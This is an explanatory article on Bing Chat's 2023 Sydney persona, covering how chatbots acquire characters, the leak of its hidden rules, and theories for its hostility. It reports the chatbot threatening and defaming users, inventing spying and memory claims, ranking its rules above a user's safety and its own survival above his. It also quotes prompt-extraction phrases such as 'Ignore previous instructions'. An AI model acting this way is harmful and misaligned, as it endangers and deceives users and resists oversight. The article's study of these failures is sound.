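# Bing Chat's Sydney persona and what its public release revealed

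## What was Bing Chat, and what gives a chatbot a character?

Bing Chat was a chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. It answered questions in ordinary language and linked to the web pages it had used. It could also write emails, poems and travel plans. It ran on an early version of GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Within days, users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot had threatened them, insisted on obvious falsehoods or professed love, often while calling itself Sydney. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations, and in November 2023 it renamed the product Copilot.

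A search chatbot's character comes partly from how developers trained the model and partly from the text the model is given when it replies. Engineers do not write its replies or rules that fix them in advance.

### From predicting words to playing an assistant

A language model is a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. Given the tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model computes a probability $p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$ for every possible next token. To produce a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

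The first phase of training is pretraining. The model predicts each next token in an enormous amount of existing writing, and after each prediction the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has no settled manner. Given the first lines of a recipe, it continues the recipe. Given a quarrel from an internet forum, it will probably write the next angry post, because such threads tend to continue that way. Given only a question, it might answer, or it might write five more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

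A model learns to produce characters at this stage, before anyone has tried to make it an assistant. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots, points out in a plain-language essay that predicting text accurately includes producing realistic dialogue between people. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a paper from August 2026, gives a reason why a model would learn this. Speakers are consistent, so a model that infers what a speaker is like can predict their words more easily. For example, a model that picks up from the first half of a letter that its writer is pedantic and short-tempered will predict the second half better.

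A chatbot's persona is the consistent character its replies display, including its name, tone and apparent aims. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) says researchers use the word vaguely and defines it as the hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across everything one speaker writes. By this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends still has one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the behaviour. Likewise, a chatbot can be cheerful about recipes and grave about illness without changing persona, but its persona has changed if its values change halfway through a conversation.

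Developers turn a base model into a product by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples they have chosen. OpenAI (2022) outlined how it did this for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released on 30 November 2022. It started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Human trainers, helped by suggestions from a model, wrote sample conversations in which they played both the user and the AI assistant. OpenAI mixed these with an older set of instructions and responses, recast as dialogue, and trained the model on the result. The model was still trained to predict text, but the text now consisted of conversations in which one party was always a helpful assistant.

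The next step was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model toward replies that people rate highly. OpenAI took messages the model had written in conversation with the trainers, had the model write several alternatives to each, and asked the trainers to rank them. It used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies as the trainers would have. It then adjusted the chatbot to earn higher scores, and repeated the process several times.

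Training gives the persona the raters' tastes, including some that nobody meant to teach. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI admitted that the model was often too wordy and kept repeating that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. The company blamed these habits on over-optimization (pushing too hard on an imperfect score) and on bias in the training data, because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

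Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's user is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) starts from a similar picture and treats as an open question how reliably a model stays in character as the Assistant during a conversation.

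The picture may understate what fine-tuning does. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) notes that fine-tuning typically trains a model only on the Assistant's lines, not the user's, so the Assistant stops being one character among equals. The study also found that fine-tuned models are better at telling when they are acting as the Assistant and when they are only taking in text. Their next-token predictions also become much more concentrated in the assistant role, most of all under the default Assistant persona. These experiments were done on other models, three years after Bing Chat, and do not settle how firmly training had fixed a persona in Microsoft's model.

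### What the model reads before each reply

The trained numbers do not change while a chatbot talks to someone. It can use earlier parts of a conversation only because the software feeds them back in as text. All the text the model reads before a reply is called the context. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), an account of the company's approach to responsible AI, lists what Bing Chat's context contained: the user's latest message, the recent history of the conversation, the top search results, and what Microsoft called the metaprompt.

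The metaprompt, which most of the industry calls a "system prompt", is a set of hidden instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Microsoft defined it as "a program that serves to guide the system's behavior", which makes it sound more binding than it is, because the model doesn't execute the metaprompt but processes it as prose, like everything else in the context. The one line that Microsoft gave as an example was an instruction to communicate in the user's language of choice. Such instructions work because fine-tuning has made the model likely, but not certain, to follow them.

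A model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data. Retrieval gets round this by fetching web pages and placing their text in the context. Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president in charge of search and AI, described the process in a February 2023 blog post, *Building the New Bing*. A component named Bing Orchestrator took the user's question and the conversation so far and generated internal search queries, in several rounds if necessary. Bing ran the queries, and the model used the results to write its reply. The system then added citations and, where they fitted, ready-made items such as a weather forecast or a share price. Microsoft called tying replies to search results in this way "grounding". It warned that grounded replies could still contain information that appeared in none of the sources, particularly with calculations, financial figures and exact dates.

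An imagined conversation shows how the pieces fit together. A user planning a holiday asks which months are driest in Lisbon, and gets a reply. She asks which museums there open on Mondays, and the reply names two. Her third question is whether she can walk from one to the other. Taken alone, that question is unanswerable, and even the search queries for it need the names of the museums, which occur only in the chatbot's previous reply. So before it answers, the model reads something like this (the lengths are invented, at 10 words for a question and 140 for a reply):

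| Text in the context | Who wrote it | Words |
|---|---|---|
| The metaprompt | Microsoft | 600 |
| First turn, on dry months | The user, then the model | 150 |
| Second turn, on museums | The user, then the model | 150 |
| Passages from web pages about the two museums and the streets between them | Strangers | 890 |
| Third question | The user | 10 |

Microsoft uses "turn" to mean one user message and the chatbot's reply. It named the ingredients but didn't disclose the exact order in which the software joined them or whether search results from earlier turns stayed in, so the table omits both details.

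Of the 1,800 words, the user has seen fewer than a fifth on her screen. Microsoft's instructions make up a third of the whole, and the model's own earlier replies about a sixth. Now let the conversation run on to a thirtieth question, with turns of the same length and the same amount of search text. The context has grown to 5,850 words. The metaprompt is down to a tenth of it, and the model's own replies account for almost 70 percent. (Microsoft spoke only of "recent" history, so the software may have dropped the oldest turns at some point. It did not say where the cut came.)

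Word counts are a crude measure, since a model can give a short instruction a great deal of weight, but they show why a persona can depend on the conversation as well as on the training. A model that predicts what comes next uses the earlier replies as evidence of who is speaking, so it is more likely to continue courteously after courteous replies and sulkily after sulky ones. Web pages are part of the same input, and a search engine can fetch pages about anything, including its own chatbot.

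### From codename to launch

The name Sydney is older than Bing Chat. Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature, based on "earlier models", that the company had begun testing in India in late 2020 (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). The Verge reported that public tests of a chatbot inside Bing began in 2021 in a small number of countries, according to MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot “for years”* (2023). The 2020 tests may have been closed to the public.

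The model that made the chatbot famous came from OpenAI. Microsoft had been OpenAI's main backer since 2019, when it invested $1 billion (O'Brien, *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI*, 2023). It invested again in 2021, and on 23 January 2023 the two companies announced a third round, which they described only as multi-year and worth multiple billions of dollars. OpenAI (2023) said that it trained all of its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and Microsoft (2023) said that it would deploy OpenAI's models across its consumer and business products.

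Ribas wrote in *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI shared its next-generation GPT model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT's public release. He called the model "game-changing" and much more powerful than GPT-3.5, and said it prompted his team to explore how to build it into search. After its release, ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, by one analysts' estimate. Microsoft's search engine trailed far behind Google's, as O'Brien noted in *Microsoft CEO says it’s important for AI to have ‘human preferences’* (2023), and the company had early access to a stronger model than ChatGPT's.

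Microsoft announced the new Bing on 7 February 2023, fifteen days after the investment. In its launch post, the company said that the chatbot ran on a next-generation OpenAI model, "more powerful than ChatGPT and customized specifically for search" (Microsoft, 2023). The release was a limited preview for desktop computers. Anyone could try sample queries, but people had to join a waiting list for the full version. Microsoft planned to admit millions within weeks.

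The post also introduced the name Prometheus, which has since caused some confusion. Microsoft called it the "Prometheus model" and in the same paragraph defined it as a "collection of capabilities and techniques" for working with OpenAI's model. Two weeks later, Ribas called it an AI model that combined Bing's index and ranking with GPT. Both descriptions refer to the whole arrangement of language model, Orchestrator and search results, not to a second language model that Microsoft had trained from scratch.

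For five weeks Microsoft would not say which OpenAI model Bing Chat used. On 14 March, the day OpenAI unveiled GPT-4, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi confirmed that users of the preview had been talking to an early version of GPT-4 all along. GeekWire described this as "largely assumed but never confirmed" until then.

### What Microsoft has not published

That confirmation identifies the model's family but not how the model was trained. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that GPT-4 was trained to predict the next token from public and licensed data and then went through RLHF. It withholds the model's size, the make-up of the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. The report describes the GPT-4 that OpenAI presented in March, but Bing had been running an earlier version since February, and the report doesn't establish how much of the RLHF that version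 had received.

Microsoft has never published which snapshot of GPT-4 it launched with, how that snapshot had been fine-tuned or by whom, what sample dialogues went into it, or whether human raters ever ranked its replies as OpenAI's trainers had ranked ChatGPT's. "Customized specifically for search" could mean further training of the model, or only the metaprompt and retrieval system around it. Roulston said that "insights" from the earlier Sydney tests had helped to inform the work on the new Bing, which could mean that engineers drew lessons from reading the old conversations or that the new model was trained on them.

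## What did Bing Chat say to its users in February 2023?

The table lists the main events of the preview's first ten days. Some dates show when a user posted a conversation, which may have taken place slightly earlier.

| February 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 | Microsoft opens the limited preview |
| 8 | Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, obtains the chatbot's hidden rules |
| 9 | Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, posts much the same text |
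| 10 | Ars Technica, a technology news site, reports the leak |
| 12 | The chatbot tells a user that the year is 2022 |
| 13 | A Reddit user describes hostile replies about the Ars Technica report |
| 14 | Ars Technica confirms the behaviour; Microsoft confirms that the rules are real; the chatbot tells von Hagen that its rules matter more than not harming him, and tells a New York Times columnist that it loves him |
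| 15 | The chatbot claims to have spied on Microsoft staff, and compares an Associated Press reporter to Hitler; Microsoft publishes its first account of the problem |
| 16 | The chatbot threatens Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor; The New York Times publishes its columnist's conversation |

### Hostility over the leaked rules

The rules were the metaprompt, and they leaked because Liu, von Hagen and several others each found a way to make the chatbot recite them. Willison (2023) printed von Hagen's version, a list of about forty short instructions, in his blog post *Bing*. Most of the instructions are about someone called Sydney, whose replies should be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Sydney must not disclose the name Sydney, and declines requests to see or change the rules because they are "confidential and permanent".

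On 14 February von Hagen gave the chatbot his name and asked what it knew about him, what it honestly thought of him, and whether protecting its rules from him was more important than not harming him. The chatbot searched the web for his name and for "Bing Chat", and its reply mentioned his recent tweet about the rules. It called him curious and intelligent, but also "a potential threat to my integrity and safety". It wrote that its rules were more important than not harming him, because they defined its identity and purpose. It said it would report him to the authorities if he tried to hack it again, then thanked him for using Bing Chat and added a smiling emoji.

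Willison took the title of his post, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first", from a sentence in that reply. Those words are a threat on their own, but the full sentence adds a second exception, for users who request harmful content. The chatbot then says that "in that case" it will add a disclaimer, summarise the search results harmlessly, or perform a similar but harmless task. The leaked rules give Sydney the same three options for harmful requests, so part of the reply is a garbled repetition of Microsoft's own safety instructions. Those instructions contain nothing like the chatbot's promise to call the authorities.

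Von Hagen himself had posed the choice between the rules and his safety, and he kept pressing the chatbot. In another exchange, which he recorded on video, he asked whether his survival mattered more than the chatbot's. "I would probably choose my own," it answered, according to Futurism. In a third, which NDTV reported the following week, he told the chatbot that it was bluffing. It replied that it could give his IP address and location to the authorities, expose his personal information, and ruin his chances of getting a job or a degree, though it had no means of doing any of these things.

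Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) reported that Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, got the chatbot to vow revenge on von Hagen, and that it then called Thompson a "bad researcher".

### Falsehoods and invented stories

The argument about the year started on 12 February, when a Reddit user asked where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing that day. The user was asking about Blackpool, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm. The film had been out for two months, but the chatbot answered that it was not yet released and would open on 16 December 2022.

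The user asked for the date, and the chatbot correctly gave it as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that December 2022 could not be in the future, the chatbot withdrew the correct date, said it was 12 February 2022, and told the user to wait about ten months for the film. The user said that his phone showed 2023, and the chatbot suggested that the phone had a virus.

The chatbot then moved from arguing about the date to criticising the user. It called him "unreasonable and stubborn" and said he had "not been a good user", while it had been "a good Bing". It offered him three choices: admit that he was wrong and apologise, stop arguing, or start again "with a better attitude", with buttons for the first two. The user did less to provoke the hostility than in any of the other famous exchanges. His messages, as Willison quotes them, are short and mild. He contradicted the chatbot,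 asked why it sounded aggressive, and protested that he meant well.

A second Reddit user asked whether the chatbot remembered their previous conversation. It said that it stored all its conversations and could recall any of them, and offered to do so, but produced an empty box. When the user asked how it felt about being unable to remember, it wrote that it felt "sad and scared". The user explained that its designers had made it that way, and it asked, "Why do I have to be Bing Search?" The user's question about feelings prompted the chatbot to express sadness, but the chatbot made up the claim about its memory.

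The spying story was prompted even more directly. On 15 February, staff at The Verge asked the chatbot for a "juicy story", according to Tangermann, in *Bing AI Claims It Spied on Microsoft Employees Through Their Webcams*. *Bing Unbound*, a news round-up, described this as a request for inside gossip about Microsoft. The chatbot claimed that it had watched its developers through their laptop webcams and could turn the cameras on and off without their noticing. In a tweet that Daily Maverick reproduced, Tom Warren of The Verge said it also claimed to have fallen in love with a developer. No evidence supported any of this, and Axios noted that the chatbot almost certainly could not do it.

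A user who asks for a juicy story should expect some invention, so the exchange is weak evidence of hostility. The clearer fault is that a product meant to answer questions accurately made a first-person confession about real people's employer, and nothing in the passages Tangermann quotes marks it as fiction.

### Accusations and threats

Press coverage of Bing Chat quickly came up in its conversations with users. Ars Technica reported the leak on 10 February, and three days later a Reddit user described showing that report to the chatbot and getting a hostile reply. On 14 February Benj Edwards of Ars Technica published a second article, which confirmed the behaviour and said the chatbot had lost its mind. Harrison Dupré, in *Bing AI Flies Into Unhinged Rage at Journalist*, reported an exchange about that article in which the chatbot wrote of Edwards, "He is the culprit and the enemy."

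An Associated Press story, carried by NBC DFW as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, describes a long conversation with AP reporter Matt O'Brien that turned hostile early. The chatbot complained about past news coverage of its mistakes, denied making them, and threatened to expose O'Brien for spreading falsehoods about it. When he asked it to explain itself, it became more hostile. It compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, called him "one of the most evil and worst people in history", and said he was too short and had an ugly face and bad teeth. It also claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s.

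O'Brien had asked about the chatbot's errors, an awkward subject but a reasonable one for a reporter or any customer to raise with a new search engine. The chatbot introduced the murder accusation, the comparisons to dictators and the insult about his teeth. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told the Associated Press that Microsoft was disingenuous to treat such failures as a matter of tone, since the chatbot could defame people and suggest that users harm others.

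When asked about the story the next day, the chatbot said that it did not recall any conversation with the Associated Press. Neither this statement nor its earlier claim to remember everything was informative, because it had no access to past conversations and could not confirm or deny what it had written in them.

Lazar posted his exchange on 16 February. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the chatbot wrote, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," and added that it could expose and ruin him. Moments later, the message was replaced by a stock apology saying that the chatbot did not know how to discuss this topic. O'Brien also saw a toxic answer vanish within seconds, and the chatbot changed the subject to the full name of a breakfast cereal mascot. Some filter was evidently checking the text, but only after the user had started to read it.

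### Two hours with Kevin Roose

The fullest record comes from Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, who talked to the chatbot for two hours on the evening of 14 February. He explained in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that he had been seeing screenshots from people who were testing its limits. Roose (2023) described the conversation in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, and the newspaper published the transcript alongside it. The transcript contains 61 messages from Roose and a reply to each. A safety filter deleted three of the replies while Roose was reading them, and the transcript has his summaries instead.

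In messages 1 to 14, Roose asked Bing Chat about itself and its rules. It said "this is Bing" and that its internal code name was confidential. He then asked, "is it Sydney?" It declined to show him its rules, but said it felt good about them and didn't want to change any. When he asked what stressed it out, it first answered that not much did, then added that inappropriate requests made it feel "sad and angry". It therefore used emotional language before he had asked for anything dark, though he had asked about emotions several times.

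In messages 15 to 30, Roose introduced Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the personality that people hide and repress, and asked what the chatbot's was like. Most of the reply summarized Jung from search results. The chatbot said it doubted that it had a shadow self, because it was "just a chat mode", but then said it might. Roose urged it to tap into the feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, warning that "this is not the real me", and said that it was tired of its rules and of the Bing team, and that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Newspapers later quoted this passage more than any other.

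He praised the chatbot's honesty and asked what destructive acts would satisfy its shadow self. The filter deleted the answer. He then rephrased the question as a hypothetical and assured the chatbot that answering would break no rules. This time a list stayed on the screen: deleting Bing's data, spreading misinformation, and manipulating users into doing illegal things. When he asked for something more extreme, the chatbot wrote about a deadly virus and stolen nuclear codes, and the filter deleted that as well.

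The chatbot then asked to change the subject. Roose asked it, "as a friend", to keep going, and in reply to his 27th message it turned hostile for the first time. It wrote that he was being "pushy or manipulative" and, a message later, "Please just leave me alone." This differed from the abuse that O'Brien received, because Roose had pressed for forbidden material after being asked to stop. Microsoft's rules called for a refusal, though hardly in that tone. Roose apologised, and the chatbot forgave him immediately.

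In messages 31 to 43, Roose moved to what he called a lighter topic, the people who had built the chatbot. It invented three of them, Alice, Bob and Carol, with surnames, hobbies and funny stories. When he remarked that he could not find them on the companies' websites, it replied that these were false names they used with it, and asked whether he thought that was fair. He said no and asked how it felt, and it then wrote for the first time that its makers were using it and lying to it. He suggested that they were afraid it would betray them, and it repeated his sentence almost word for word before elaborating on it.

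A third answer was deleted, this one about how Bing Chat might hack into systems. Its next replies ended with several questions, including "Do you believe me? Do you trust me? Do you like me?" Roose said he trusted and liked it. It offered him a question, a secret or a hug, and he asked for a secret it had never told anyone.

In messages 44 to 58, Bing Chat told Roose that its secret was that it was not Bing. "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you," it wrote. It also falsely claimed to be a chat mode of Codex, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. Roose asked why it loved him, told it that this was "pretty weird", and suggested that it might be manipulating him. Then he tried to change the subject. He asked about its new responsibilities at Bing, and it wrote that it hated them and cared only about him. He asked outright for a change of topic, and it offered to talk about love. When he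 said that he was married, it told him that he did not love his spouse. He replied that they had just had a lovely Valentine's Day dinner, and it wrote that the dinner had been boring. The conversation also turned to films and programming languages, but the chatbot brought both topics back to love, the second through the phrase "the language of love".

**Messages 59 to 61.** Finally, Roose asked Bing Chat to switch back into search mode and help him buy a rake. It immediately gave sensible advice on handles and tines, without mentioning love. He thanked it, calling it Sydney, and it asked whether he wanted to talk about something else. "no, but i get the feeling you do," he wrote. It replied that it just wanted to love him and be loved by him.

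Roose wrote that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere". That is fair about romantic love, which he had not mentioned, and even more so about his marriage. But he had spent an hour asking about the chatbot's hidden feelings, sympathising with its complaints and rewarding it for confiding in him, and he had just told it that he liked it and wanted to hear a secret. His column also says that it would not drop its quest for his love even after he asked for help buying a rake, but in the transcript his own last message invites it to resume.

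He plainly did not invite the chatbot's persistence. Although he had said that he was uncomfortable, the replies returned to love each of the four times he proposed another subject. They also became mechanical, and 15 of the 18 replies from the declaration onward end with the same three questions about belief, trust and liking.

### Were the conversations real?

Chat screenshots are easy to fake. Willison thought the *Avatar* exchange looked like a prank, but decided it was probably genuine because it resembled other examples and the user's posting history looked ordinary. Those reasons are weak, since a forger could imitate the other examples. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found stronger evidence. He had also doubted the screenshots, so he asked the chatbot about a different film, *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, and got a similar argument. *Users Say Microsoft's AI-Powered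 Chatbot Gaslights and Abuses*, an article in the Daily Wire, a partisan conservative outlet, quoted his post.

Thompson wrote in his newsletter, Stratechery, that using the same prompts as other people never seemed to work, and that he succeeded only by following up von Hagen's tweet. His failures suggest that no fixed wording reliably produced the hostile replies. They do not show that anyone had forged anything, because chance affects every reply and Microsoft was changing the product daily.

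The strongest support comes from news organisations and Microsoft, which had reputations to lose. Ars Technica independently confirmed the behaviour, and the Associated Press and The New York Times reported what the chatbot had written to their own staff. Microsoft confirmed that the leaked rules were real, and its spokesperson, Roulston, called them "part of an evolving list of controls", according to BGR. Details in the transcripts also support this. When the chatbot told Roose that it was not Bing, it said it was not a system giving "informative, visual, logical and actionable responses", and the text von Hagen had posted five days earlier lists the same four adjectives in the same order.

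Forgery is therefore a small worry compared with selection. People posted the conversations that shocked or amused them, journalists wrote about the most striking of these, and round-ups included only some of those. *AI #1*, a newsletter issue on the affair, took its examples from another writer's list of the "most prominent and clear" cases and left some out. The publicity also changed what people typed. Roose tested the chatbot's limits because he had seen others do it, and Thompson started from von Hagen's tweet. By mid-February, many Bing Chat users were trying to bring out the Sydney persona.

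### How common were hostile replies?

Nobody outside Microsoft can say how often Bing Chat was hostile to its users, and the figures Microsoft released do not help much. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post of 15 February about the first week, Microsoft reported that 71 percent of users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs-up, but it did not say how many people had voted. Most users of most products never press such a button, and those who do may differ from the rest. The votes also do not show how many answers were hostile, because a thumbs-down could have been for a wrong football score as easily as for an insult, and somebody who enjoyed a tirade could have given it a thumbs-up.

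The same post said the trouble arose in "long, extended chat sessions of 15 or more questions" and that most users would not run into it. An update two days later, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, added that only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Together, the two statements do not establish that hostile replies were confined to a tiny fraction of conversations, because a conversation with 50 messages is much longer than one with 15 questions. It has 25 turns if Microsoft counted the chatbot's messages as well as the user's, and 50 if it counted only the user's.

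Several of the exchanges were also too short to fit Microsoft's description. It fits Roose's conversation, in which the question about Jung was his fifteenth, but the Associated Press found the chatbot defensive after a handful of questions about its mistakes. After about eight of the messages that Willison reproduces or describes, the chatbot was telling the user who asked about *Avatar* that he was wasting its time. The reply that weighed von Hagen's safety against the rules opens with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that the leaked rules allow only at the beginning of a conversation, so it was probably the first thing the chatbot wrote to him that day.

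WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023), a report by National Public Radio, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft executive, as later calling the cases "literally a handful of examples" among what were by then a million testers. He was comparing only the cases that became known with the number of testers, most of whom presumably used the chatbot more than once and published nothing.

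The press coverage is weak evidence of how often Bing Chat turned hostile. Suppose, for illustration, that users held 500,000 conversations in the ten days. If one in 500 turned hostile, there were 1,000 hostile conversations. If one in 25,000 did, there were 20. Twenty would have been enough to supply every story the newspapers ran, so the coverage would look much the same in either case.

The published cases show what the chatbot could write and roughly what prompted it, which varied a good deal. Von Hagen dared it to carry out its threats, The Verge asked for gossip, and Roose worked for an hour to bring out a dark side. O'Brien asked critical questions. The man who wanted to see *Avatar* only corrected a mistake about the date, and Hutchins got a similar result by doing the same on purpose. Correcting a search engine is ordinary, so users could encounter hostility without seeking it,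 even if that rarely happened.

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns each and fifty turns a day.

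## Why did Bing Chat turn hostile when ChatGPT had not?

Microsoft capped conversations at five turns because it blamed long conversations for the hostility. Others blamed the model's training, its hidden instructions, its access to the web, its size, or the character Microsoft wanted it to have. Several of these causes could have acted together. But ChatGPT had been answering the public since November 2022, often at length and often under provocation, without becoming known for threats and insults. A good explanation has to identify a difference between the two products.

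Bing Chat certainly ran on a newer model than ChatGPT, had different hidden instructions and could search the web during a conversation, which ChatGPT could not yet do. The dispute is mostly about how much their training differed.

### Long conversations

Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, posted on 15 February 2023, gave two reasons why chats of 15 or more questions went wrong. The model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the tone of the messages it received. Microsoft kept to this account. On 21 February, Jordi Ribas wrote that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model" (Fortune, 2023), and by April Microsoft was calling the problem "conversational drift".

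Mikhail Parakhin, who ran the Microsoft unit that included Bing, gave a more specific explanation on Twitter. He said that in long exchanges the model mixed up the labels showing who wrote each part of the text it received. If a user had been rude for several turns, the model might start predicting the user's next message instead of writing a reply. The argument would then continue because arguments in text usually do.

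A chatbot can copy a user's tone without making that mistake. An essay in the AI Incident Database compares chatbots to performers in improvised comedy, who follow a "Yes, and" rule of accepting a partner's premise and adding to it. This fits much of Kevin Roose's conversation, in which the chatbot took up the shadow self and the fear of betrayal that he suggested.

Parakhin's version fits the famous transcripts less well, because the chatbot usually distinguished itself from the user. It told the man asking about *Avatar* that he had been a bad user and that it had been a good Bing. A model that had mistaken itself for the user would have complained about Bing. Neither copied tone nor length explains that exchange. The man's messages were mild, and although Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had suggested that the length of the odd conversation might be to blame, My Modern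 Met pointed out that the *Avatar* argument seemed to start almost immediately, as soon as the chatbot had given a false answer.

Conversation length helps explain why a quarrel got worse once it had started, since hostile replies in the context make further ones more likely, but something else must have caused the first hostile reply.

Even if hostile replies did cluster in long conversations, that would not show that length had confused the model. Suppose every reply has a 1 percent chance of starting a quarrel, however long the conversation has lasted. The chance of at least one quarrel in $n$ turns is $1 - 0.99^n$, which is about 5 percent for five turns and about 40 percent for fifty. The longer conversation would be about eight times as likely to include a quarrel only because it contains more replies.

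Microsoft could have separated the two effects with its own records by taking conversations that had stayed civil for a given number of turns and counting how often the next reply was hostile. If length confuses the model, that rate should rise with the number of turns. Microsoft did measure conversation length, and its spokesman Frank Shaw said that 90 percent of conversations had fewer than 15 messages, according to The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* (2023). It has not published the rate of hostile replies at each length.

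### Too little human feedback

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, proposed in February 2023 that the two chatbots behaved differently because they were trained differently. He guessed that Bing Chat ran on a GPT-4 model that Microsoft had hurriedly fine-tuned on sample dialogues, with little or no RLHF, because OpenAI would not share "the crown jewels of years of user feedback". Willison quoted Branwen in *I've been thinking how Sydney can be so different from ChatGPT* and said the idea matched some of his own suspicions.

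A model trained only on sample dialogues gets little practice at continuing a conversation that has already gone wrong, because nobody puts bad replies into the samples. So after one odd reply, the conversation no longer resembles the training samples, and the next reply is likely to be odder. Robots trained by imitation have the same problem. For example, a self-driving car trained only on good driving doesn't learn how to get back from the edge of the road.

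RLHF trains a model on its own replies, including bad ones, so raters can mark down an insult. A model trained this way should be less likely to go wrong and more likely to recover if it does.

Recovery matters a great deal in long conversations. Keep the invented 1 percent chance that a reply starts a quarrel. If the model always recovers by its next reply, a conversation of 50 turns contains half a hostile reply on average. If it never recovers, every later reply is hostile too, and the average is

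$$\sum_{t=1}^{50} \left(1 - 0.99^{t}\right) \approx 11.$$

In a five-turn conversation, the corresponding averages are 0.05 and 0.15. Capping the number of turns therefore helps most with a model that can't recover. This would explain why Microsoft blamed the length of conversations, even if the underlying fault was in the training.

The transcripts give mixed support. The chatbot kept declaring its love to Roose, which looks like a failure to recover. Yet it had forgiven him at once after their earlier quarrel, and it switched to the subject of rakes without trouble. Branwen also pointed to the repetition. Base models are prone to loops in which one phrase brings on the next, and human raters dislike them, so ChatGPT seldom fell into one. Bing Chat's repeated questions to Roose look like such a loop.

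The timing is also consistent with this explanation. OpenAI said it spent six months adjusting GPT-4 with human feedback before releasing the model in March 2023. The copy Microsoft saw in the summer of 2022 could have had little of that training, but OpenAI may have supplied newer copies before Bing Chat launched in February.

Branwen found further support in Microsoft's description of its work. In the launch presentation, Sarah Bird, who led the company's responsible-AI engineering for the model, said that Microsoft and OpenAI were improving its behaviour "through fine-tuning", and she never mentioned RLHF. This is weak evidence, because many researchers use "fine-tuning" for any further training, including RLHF, and a launch presentation is unlikely to describe methods in full. Branwen also thought it suspicious that Microsoft could get the model to conduct thousands of potentially harmful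 conversations in testing, but the model was playing a hostile user in those tests, and a model with plenty of RLHF can do that on request.

He later wrote that events had confirmed his hypothesis, but they confirmed only part of it. He had been right that the model was a GPT-4, when many people expected a version of GPT-3.5, but Microsoft did not mention RLHF in its March statement. He also cited a Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said OpenAI had warned against launching without more training, which might well mean RLHF but might also mean more sample dialogues.

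His third piece of evidence was a tweet by Parakhin, which OnMSFT reproduced. At the start of March, Microsoft let users choose between three modes, Creative, Balanced and Precise. When somebody asked what the switch changed, Parakhin replied, "Multiple changes, including differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models, different prompts, etc." Branwen took this to mean that some models had only been fine-tuned, and that RLHF might be new to the product. Tweakers, a Dutch technology site, also treated these as two possibilities, writing that the modes might use models with slightly different tuning, or different RLHF models. But "differently" can apply to both words, which would mean that every mode's model had been through both kinds of training. On either reading, the tweet is good evidence that Microsoft was using RLHF on 1 March. It isn't evidence of whether Microsoft was using it on 7 February,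 because the product had changed daily in between.

Parakhin also said that the first Sydney ran on Turing-Megatron, an older Microsoft language model, that the team had changed it by "gradual iterations", and that the current version used the best model OpenAI had produced. Branwen inferred that Microsoft had put GPT-4 into a system built for a weaker model, and had perhaps trained it on dialogues from its earlier chatbots. He thought those dialogues might be the source of the emoji and the gushing, wounded tone. Nobody has published them, so this explanation remains a guess.

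A model that has had extensive RLHF can also produce hostile replies. Raters might have rewarded an assertive, emotional character. Or Microsoft might have received a model with RLHF and then weakened the effect with its own fine-tuning, as Branwen himself suggested. His hypothesis still explains more than Microsoft's, because the difference from ChatGPT that he proposed would affect both how quarrels started and how long they lasted. To settle the question, Microsoft or OpenAI would have to publish the training record, or run the February model on the famous conversations alongside a copy that had received more RLHF.

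### The hidden rules

The metaprompt instructed Sydney to conceal its name and its rules. The version that Kevin Liu obtained, which Willison reproduces, also restricts content, for example by forbidding jokes and poems for influential politicians.

Many users tried to get the chatbot to reveal its name and rules. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire* (2023) lists two of the commands they tried, "Ignore previous instructions" and "You are in Developer Override Mode". In ordinary writing, someone guarding a secret from an intruder tends to become suspicious or angry. The rules may have made anger a more natural continuation of the conversation, even though they did not tell the chatbot to be angry.

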